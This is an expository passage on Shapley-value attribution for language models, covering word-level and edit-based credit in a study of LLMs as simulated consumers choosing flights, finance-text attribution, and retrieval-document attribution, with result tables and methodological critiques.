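Recent tests on language models have assigned credit to units other than words. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among the sources that a model uses to answer a question. One experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, and compared the credits with labels marking which sources were relevant. On two of the three datasets, the paper's faster approximation matched the labels better than the full Shapley calculation did. This can happen only if the labels measure something other than the Shapley value, so agreement with them doesn't establish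 how much each source influenced the model.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) assigned credit to internal features of GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards. These features were patterns that a second network had extracted from the model's activity. Using pairs of sentences that differed only by a known change in sentiment, they tested whether the credits identified the features involved. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.792 when the change inserted sentiment and 0.520 when it deleted it.

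This limitation is stricter for word-level credits because only words in the text can be players. If a reviewer deletes "not" from "not good", the missing word cannot receive any credit.

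## Word-by-word audits of large language model prompts

Some market researchers now use large language models as stand-ins for customers. They describe two products, ask the model which it prefers, and treat the answers as evidence of what people would buy. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) uses Shapley values to measure how much such an answer depends on the products and how much on the rest of the prompt. The results below come from the paper's 2026 revision, which covers four models with public weights. This let Mohammadi read the models' answer probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers.

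The prompt in the main example asks which of two flights from Chicago to Atlanta the model prefers. Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B costs $350 and takes two. The prompt ends by asking for a single letter, A or B. Changes unrelated to the flights can affect the answer. For Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability of choosing flight A from 0.438 to 0.531. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, adding five blank lines in the same place lowered that probability from 0.915 to 0.593.

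### The word game

Mohammadi divides the answer among the pieces of the prompt in what the paper calls the word game. The flight prompt has 49 players. Each price or travel time is one player, including its unit, and the others are the remaining words, the line breaks and the punctuation marks that follow the prices and times. An underscore replaces each absent word, while absent line breaks and separate punctuation marks simply disappear. The score of a prompt x is the log-odds of "A" against "B":

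$$f(x) = \log \frac{p(A; x)}{p(B; x)}$$

Pieces with positive credit push the answer towards "A", and pieces with negative credit push it towards "B". Mohammadi sampled 1,000 orders for each question, which takes up to 50,000 prompts. The other two models were Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model answered 16 versions of the flight question, covering every combination of the two prices and two travel times. Each also answered 16 versions of a hotel question and 16 of a smartphone question.

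To summarise the credits, Mohammadi adds up the absolute credits of the two prices and two travel times and divides by the total for all players. This attribute share was 11.2% for Muse Glimmer's answer to the main example. The table shows the credits for these four values and the four other pieces with the largest credits.

| Piece | Shapley value | Alone effect | Left-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
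| "$200" | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B" in the instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |
| "B" as the second flight's label | −0.95 | −3.88 | −1.75 |
| "or" in the instruction | −0.72 | −0.12 | −3.06 |
| "A" in the instruction | 0.44 | 0.69 | −1.13 |

The final "B" in the instruction received more absolute credit than all four prices and times together. Across the 16 flight questions, the instruction received a median of 40.1% of Muse Glimmer's total credit.

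### A reference that favours flight A

Knowing how the model responds to the reference input makes the credit for "B" easier to interpret. The 49 credits for this prompt add up to about −3.4, and the complete prompt scores log(0.438/0.562) = −0.25. By efficiency, the reference must score about 3.1. This means that, given only underscores and a choice between the two letters, Muse Glimmer chooses "A" with a probability of about 0.96.

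The credits therefore account for the score's fall from 3.1 to −0.25, and much of the credit for "B" comes from correcting the model's preference for "A" when given underscores. Adding the final "B" to the reference lowers the score by 4.94. In the complete prompt, its left-out effect is only −2.00, about the same size as that of a price or a travel time.

Words that carry no information about the flights can also have large effects when underscores replace nearly everything else. The "with" in the description of flight B raises the score by 1.44 if it is the only word present, while "$200" raises it by 0.25. Another difficulty is that the log-odds compare "A" with "B" however unlikely both are, and a prompt with its instruction hidden gives little indication that the answer should be a letter. Even for one complete prompt, Gemma 4 12B gave the two letters a combined probability of only 5%.

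Mohammadi acknowledges that the underscores are not a neutral reference, and gives an artificial example of how much this can matter. In the example, every readable question scores 1 if a product attribute is good and 0 if it is bad, however the question is worded. If the wording is masked, the score is −C. In the word game, a good attribute gets a credit of 1/2 and the wording gets C + 1/2. With C = 4, the attribute share is 0.5/5 = 10%, although rewording the question would never change the answer. A low attribute share therefore doesn't establish that a model's choice depends on how the question is worded.

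### Four players among 49

The share also depends on the number of pieces. If all 49 pieces had credits of equal size, the four prices and times would hold 4/49 of the total, or 8.2%. Muse Glimmer's median share across the 16 flight questions was 8.6%, so a price or travel time typically had about as much credit as the average piece. For the other models, the median share implies that the four values had much more credit on average than the other 45 pieces.

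| Model | Median attribute share | Average credit of a price or time, as a multiple of the average for other pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 8.6% | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19.1% | 2.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 26.3% | 4.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.7% | 6.8 |

Most of the credit went to other parts of the prompt in every model, but for Gemma 4 31B this is partly because there are so many other parts. The hotel and smartphone questions gave similar results, with a highest median of 40.1%.

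The models can compare flights. In ten of the 16 questions, one flight is better on price or time and no worse on the other. All four models chose the better flight in all ten, with a probability above 0.9.

### Why removing a price does more than its credit suggests

Hiding "$200" in the complete prompt lowers Muse Glimmer's score by 1.88, about ten times the word's Shapley value of 0.19. The two numbers differ because a price is useful only in comparison with the other price, and the model also needs the labels that connect each price to a letter and some indication of what to answer. In a typical coalition, underscores replace many of these pieces.

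A simplified example shows how much this can reduce the credit. Suppose "$200" affected the score only when nine particular pieces were also visible, and then raised it by 1.88. "$200" is the last of those ten pieces to be restored in a tenth of all orders, so its credit would be 0.188. The real pattern is less simple, since "$200" has an effect of 0.25 when it alone is visible, but the same averaging applies.

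For "$350", the Shapley value does not show even the direction of the effect. In the complete prompt, the high price of flight B pushes the model towards "A" by 1.50, as expected, but its Shapley value is −0.03, with a standard error of 0.02. Someone who read this value as the influence of the price would conclude that the price had no effect.

Such disagreements were common. For the flight questions, the median rank correlation between the pieces' Shapley values and the effects of leaving each piece out was 0.46 to 0.62, depending on the model. The correlation with the effects of including each piece alone was only 0.20 to 0.38. Mohammadi therefore reports all three numbers for each piece.

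### Is a single word as stable as the total?

Mohammadi repeated the word game for Qwen 3.8 27B with other replacements for absent words and other scales for the score. In the original game, which replaced absent words with underscores and measured the score in log-odds, the median attribute share was 19.1%. The table compares each alternative with that game. There are 784 credits, 49 for each of the 16 flight questions.

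| Alternative | Median attribute share | Credits with the same sign | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | 24.6% | 556 (71%) | 0.67 |
| Random tokens, draw 1 | 21.8% | 586 (75%) | 0.65 |
| Random tokens, draw 2 | 21.8% | 554 (71%) | 0.64 |
| Random tokens, draw 3 | 23.3% | 567 (72%) | 0.64 |
| Random tokens, draw 4 | 22.4% | 569 (73%) | 0.59 |
| Random tokens, draw 5 | 19.4% | 582 (74%) | 0.58 |
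| Probability of "A" | 16.4% | 695 (89%) | 0.94 |
| Logarithm of that probability | 24.2% | 684 (87%) | 0.94 |

Prices and times receive less than half of the credit under every alternative. The credits for single words are much less stable. Changing the reference reversed the sign of 25% to 29% of them, so a word that had seemed to favour flight A often seemed to favour flight B. The total for prices and times can still stay almost the same, because it ignores signs and doesn't depend on how credit is divided among the other 45 pieces.

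Some of these reversals probably involve words with credits near zero, where a change of sign means little. Sampling error could also explain some of them, although increasing the number of orders from 1,000 to 10,000 for one prompt changed no credit by more than 0.063. Numerical error is larger for Qwen than for the other models, because the same prompt's score could vary by up to 0.25 depending on which other prompts the software processed with it. Still, rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.67 are low enough to allow considerable real differences between references. Changing the scale of the score had a smaller effect on the ranking, partly because those comparisons reuse the same model calls.

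The choice of players affected the share more than the choice of reference or scale. In one version, Mohammadi grouped the prompt into ten spans, most of them phrases such as "costs $200". In another, each of the four values was a separate player and the rest of the prompt was a fifth.

| Players | Share if all credits were equal | Median attribute share |
|---|---|---|
| 49 words and other pieces | 8.2% | 19.1% |
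| 10 spans | 40% | 40.8% |
| 4 values and the rest of the prompt | 80% | 64.7% |

For the same model and the same 16 questions, the credit that prices and times receive depends on how the prompt is divided into players. With 49 players, the average credit of a price or time is 2.7 times that of another piece. With ten, the phrases containing the prices and times have about the same average credit as the other phrases. With five, each price or time has less than half the credit of the single player that contains the rest of the prompt.

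When words are grouped, a phrase gets the credit of every word in it, positive and negative contributions inside a group can cancel, and interactions are split among fewer members. Grouping raised the share for all 16 questions here, but Mohammadi constructs a small game in which it lowers the share from 40% to 37.5%. The share also depends on which words count as product information. When Mohammadi also counted words such as "flights", "costs" and the answer letters, the median share rose from 19.1% to 75.7%, although the credits did not change.

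### A game made of complete questions

The paper's second method, the edit game, avoids underscores. Its players are changes to the prompt, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at" or adding a blank line. The reference is the original prompt, and a coalition is the prompt with some of the changes made, so the model always receives a complete question that a researcher could have written. The flight version has ten changes to the wording or layout and an eleventh that switches the price of flight A between $200 and $350. These eleven changes give 2,048 combinations, few enough for Mohammadi to compute exact Shapley values.

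For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten presentation changes together received more absolute credit than the price change in half of the 16 flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more than the other ten combined in three-quarters of the questions. The number of players also affects this comparison of ten changes against one, and a longer list of presentation changes would probably have received a larger total. In Muse Glimmer, the median credit for the price change was 1.51, while the highest median for any single presentation change was 0.33.

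The edit game gives better evidence of sensitivity to phrasing than the word game, because its results can't come from the model's response to missing words. In the main example, raising the price of flight A lowered Muse Glimmer's score by 3.25 with the original wording and by 2.50 after all ten presentation changes. Mohammadi also fitted each model's scores to the differences in price and travel time to estimate how large a price difference offsets one hour of travel. Across the 1,024 wordings, the estimate for Muse Glimmer ranged from about $47 to $86. For each of the other three models, the highest and lowest estimates were only $12 to $15 apart.

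Across the same 1,024 wordings, writing "only $200" instead of "$200" did not consistently make Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight. Adding "only" lowered the probability of that choice in 429 wordings, raised it in 347 and left it unchanged in 248. Its Shapley value among the edits was 0.03. In one comparison, "only" raised the probability from 0.438 to 0.531, which on its own looks like the human tendency to respond to how a price is presented.

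The word game compares "costs" with an underscore, while the edit game compares it with "is priced at". Credits in the two games were only weakly related. For each presentation change, Mohammadi compared its absolute credit in the edit game with the total absolute credit of the words it affected in the word game. The median rank correlation was between 0.07 and 0.27 for the four models. A word with a large credit is therefore not necessarily one that researchers should avoid rewording.

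The credit for a description of the respondent can also be misleadingly small. Adding the sentence "You are a consumer" before the flight question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, a change of about 2.1 in log-odds. In the word game, the sentence received about 1% of the credit. The game compares the sentence with a row of underscores, while the change in probability is measured against no description. If the sentence works by changing how the model responds to many other words, the Shapley formula also splits the credit for that interaction among all the words involved.

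### A more favourable view from finance

*Shapley in Context*, published in July 2026, argues that Baseline Shapley values explain financial text in ways that agree with expert knowledge. It states several expectations as axioms. A word that never lowers the score relative to its replacement must not get negative credit. If "strong" always scores at least as high as "stable", it must get at least as much credit in the same sentence. Similar rules cover two words in one text and one word under two models.

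Baseline Shapley satisfies all of these rules because each word's credit is an average of changes in score, with positive weights. If none of the changes is negative, the credit can't be negative. If every change for one word is at least as large as the matching change for another, the first word's credit is at least as large as the second's.

The proofs assume that the comparison holds for every setting of the other words. This condition is hard to meet in language, because "strong" is good news before "earnings" but not before "headwinds", and "not" can reverse its effect. If the condition fails in some contexts, the theorem guarantees nothing about the credit. An analyst who has computed the exact values can check the condition for the coalitions in the game, which are the only contexts that enter the formula. For a word in the flight prompt, that would mean checking 2⁴⁸ contexts.

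The paper's short examples are small enough to check. One uses BART-Large-MNLI, a model that sorts text into categories without special training, to classify a company described as a leading AI lending marketplace. The two players are the words "AI" and "lending", and the analyst represents a word's absence by deleting it from the text.

| Words present | Probability of "technology" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 |
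| "AI" | 0.82 |
| "lending" | 0.05 |
| both | 0.56 |

"AI" raises the probability by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it, so its credit is about 0.55. "Lending" lowers the probability by 0.19 without "AI" and by 0.26 with it, so its credit is about −0.22. Each word moves the probability in the same direction in both contexts, so the signs of the credits are trustworthy. All four texts are also ordinary English, as in Mohammadi's edit game.

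Other examples use a replacement chosen by hand for each phrase. FinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial text, gives a sentence reporting strong quarterly earnings a score of 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. The reference removes "strong", replaces "earnings" with "financial statement", and changes the quarter to a year. It is readable and scores −0.04, close to neutral. "Strong" receives 0.95 of the 0.98 difference between the two scores. Removing "strong" has such a clear effect that another sensible reference would probably give a similar result.

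The interpretation is less secure when the differences are small. In a sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" gets 0.12 and "earnings" gets 0.04, which the paper explains by the importance of margins to a growing carmaker. But the replacement for "gross margin" is "figure" and the replacement for "earnings" is "item", so the two credits come from different comparisons. Swapping the replacements would be an easy check. Also, the theorem implies that if "gross margin" mattered more in every context, it would get at least as much credit, but its larger credit doesn't prove that it matters more in every context.

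The paper also proves that credits for different words under different models are not comparable in general, even if one word has the larger effect when each is added alone to the reference text. The Shapley formula also includes each word's effect after other words have been restored, and those effects can reverse which word receives more credit.

One application assigns credit to whole sections instead of words. The players are the risk headings in a company's annual report, and GPT-5.2 rates the risk described in the text from 0 to 10. An average report has about five headings, so an exact calculation needs about 32 ratings. GPT-5.2 gave the 2022 report of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, a 10. Credit risks received 4.04 of this rating, market and liquidity risks 2.75, and general risks 0.22. The 95% confidence intervals from 30 runs extended at most 0.12 on either side.

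This ranking agrees with the usual account of the collapse, but GPT-5.2's training data may have included that account. Wells Fargo, which didn't collapse, also received a 10 for its 2024 report, so the total doesn't distinguish the two banks. Because ratings can't exceed 10, two sections that would each justify the maximum rating alone duplicate each other in the game and share the credit.

The paper proposes using an empty text as the reference to measure how much each section of such a report contributes to the total risk, and the previous year's report to measure how much each section's changes contribute. It uses the empty text for the two banks and the previous year's report for Crocs, the shoe company, so it doesn't show how the ranking for a single report would change with the reference.

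### Long prompts and retrieved documents

Sections are also natural players when a model answers a question from documents retrieved by a search system. *TextGenSHAP* computes credits first for whole documents, then for sentences in the highest-scoring documents, and finally for words in the highest-scoring sentences. This makes prompts of thousands of tokens manageable, but the sentences and words in low-scoring documents never receive their own credits. Documents that contain the same fact share the credit for it, as synonyms do, so all of them could fall below the cut-off.

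The method also changes the formula by counting only increases in an answer's probability. Suppose the model answers correctly when given document 1 alone, but not when given document 2 alone, both documents or neither. The ordinary Shapley values are 0.5 for document 1 and −0.5 for document 2. They sum to zero because the model is wrong both with no documents and with the two together. When only increases count, document 2 gets 0, which hides the fact that adding it to document 1 made the answer wrong. The credits then sum to 0.5, although the probability of the right answer is the same with both documents as with neither.

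To find the words in a document that support a particular word of the answer, such as a name or a year, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, replace the language model with a simpler one instead of masking the prompt. They store each token in the document with a numerical representation of the text before it. To explain a word in the answer, they find the stored texts most similar to the text before that word, and let the tokens that followed them vote on what comes next. A coalition has the value 1 if its tokens vote for the word the language model produced, and 0 otherwise.

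This game needs no mask token, and its structure allows exact Shapley values without random sampling. But removing a token removes only its vote. The token remains in the stored text before every later token, so it still influences their representations. The credits also describe the voting model, which may give the same answer as the language model for different reasons.

The choice of value function rules out some explanations in advance. Xiao and colleagues use a formula in which adding a token can help the vote only if the token is the same as the word being explained. If a model answers "no" because a document contains "never", that word can't receive positive credit. They report improvements of 11% to 23% in accuracy over earlier methods on two benchmarks for finding supporting text. Those results are relevant to someone who checks a quoted date by looking for the same date in the source,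 but they don't show that the language model relied on the tokens with the most credit.
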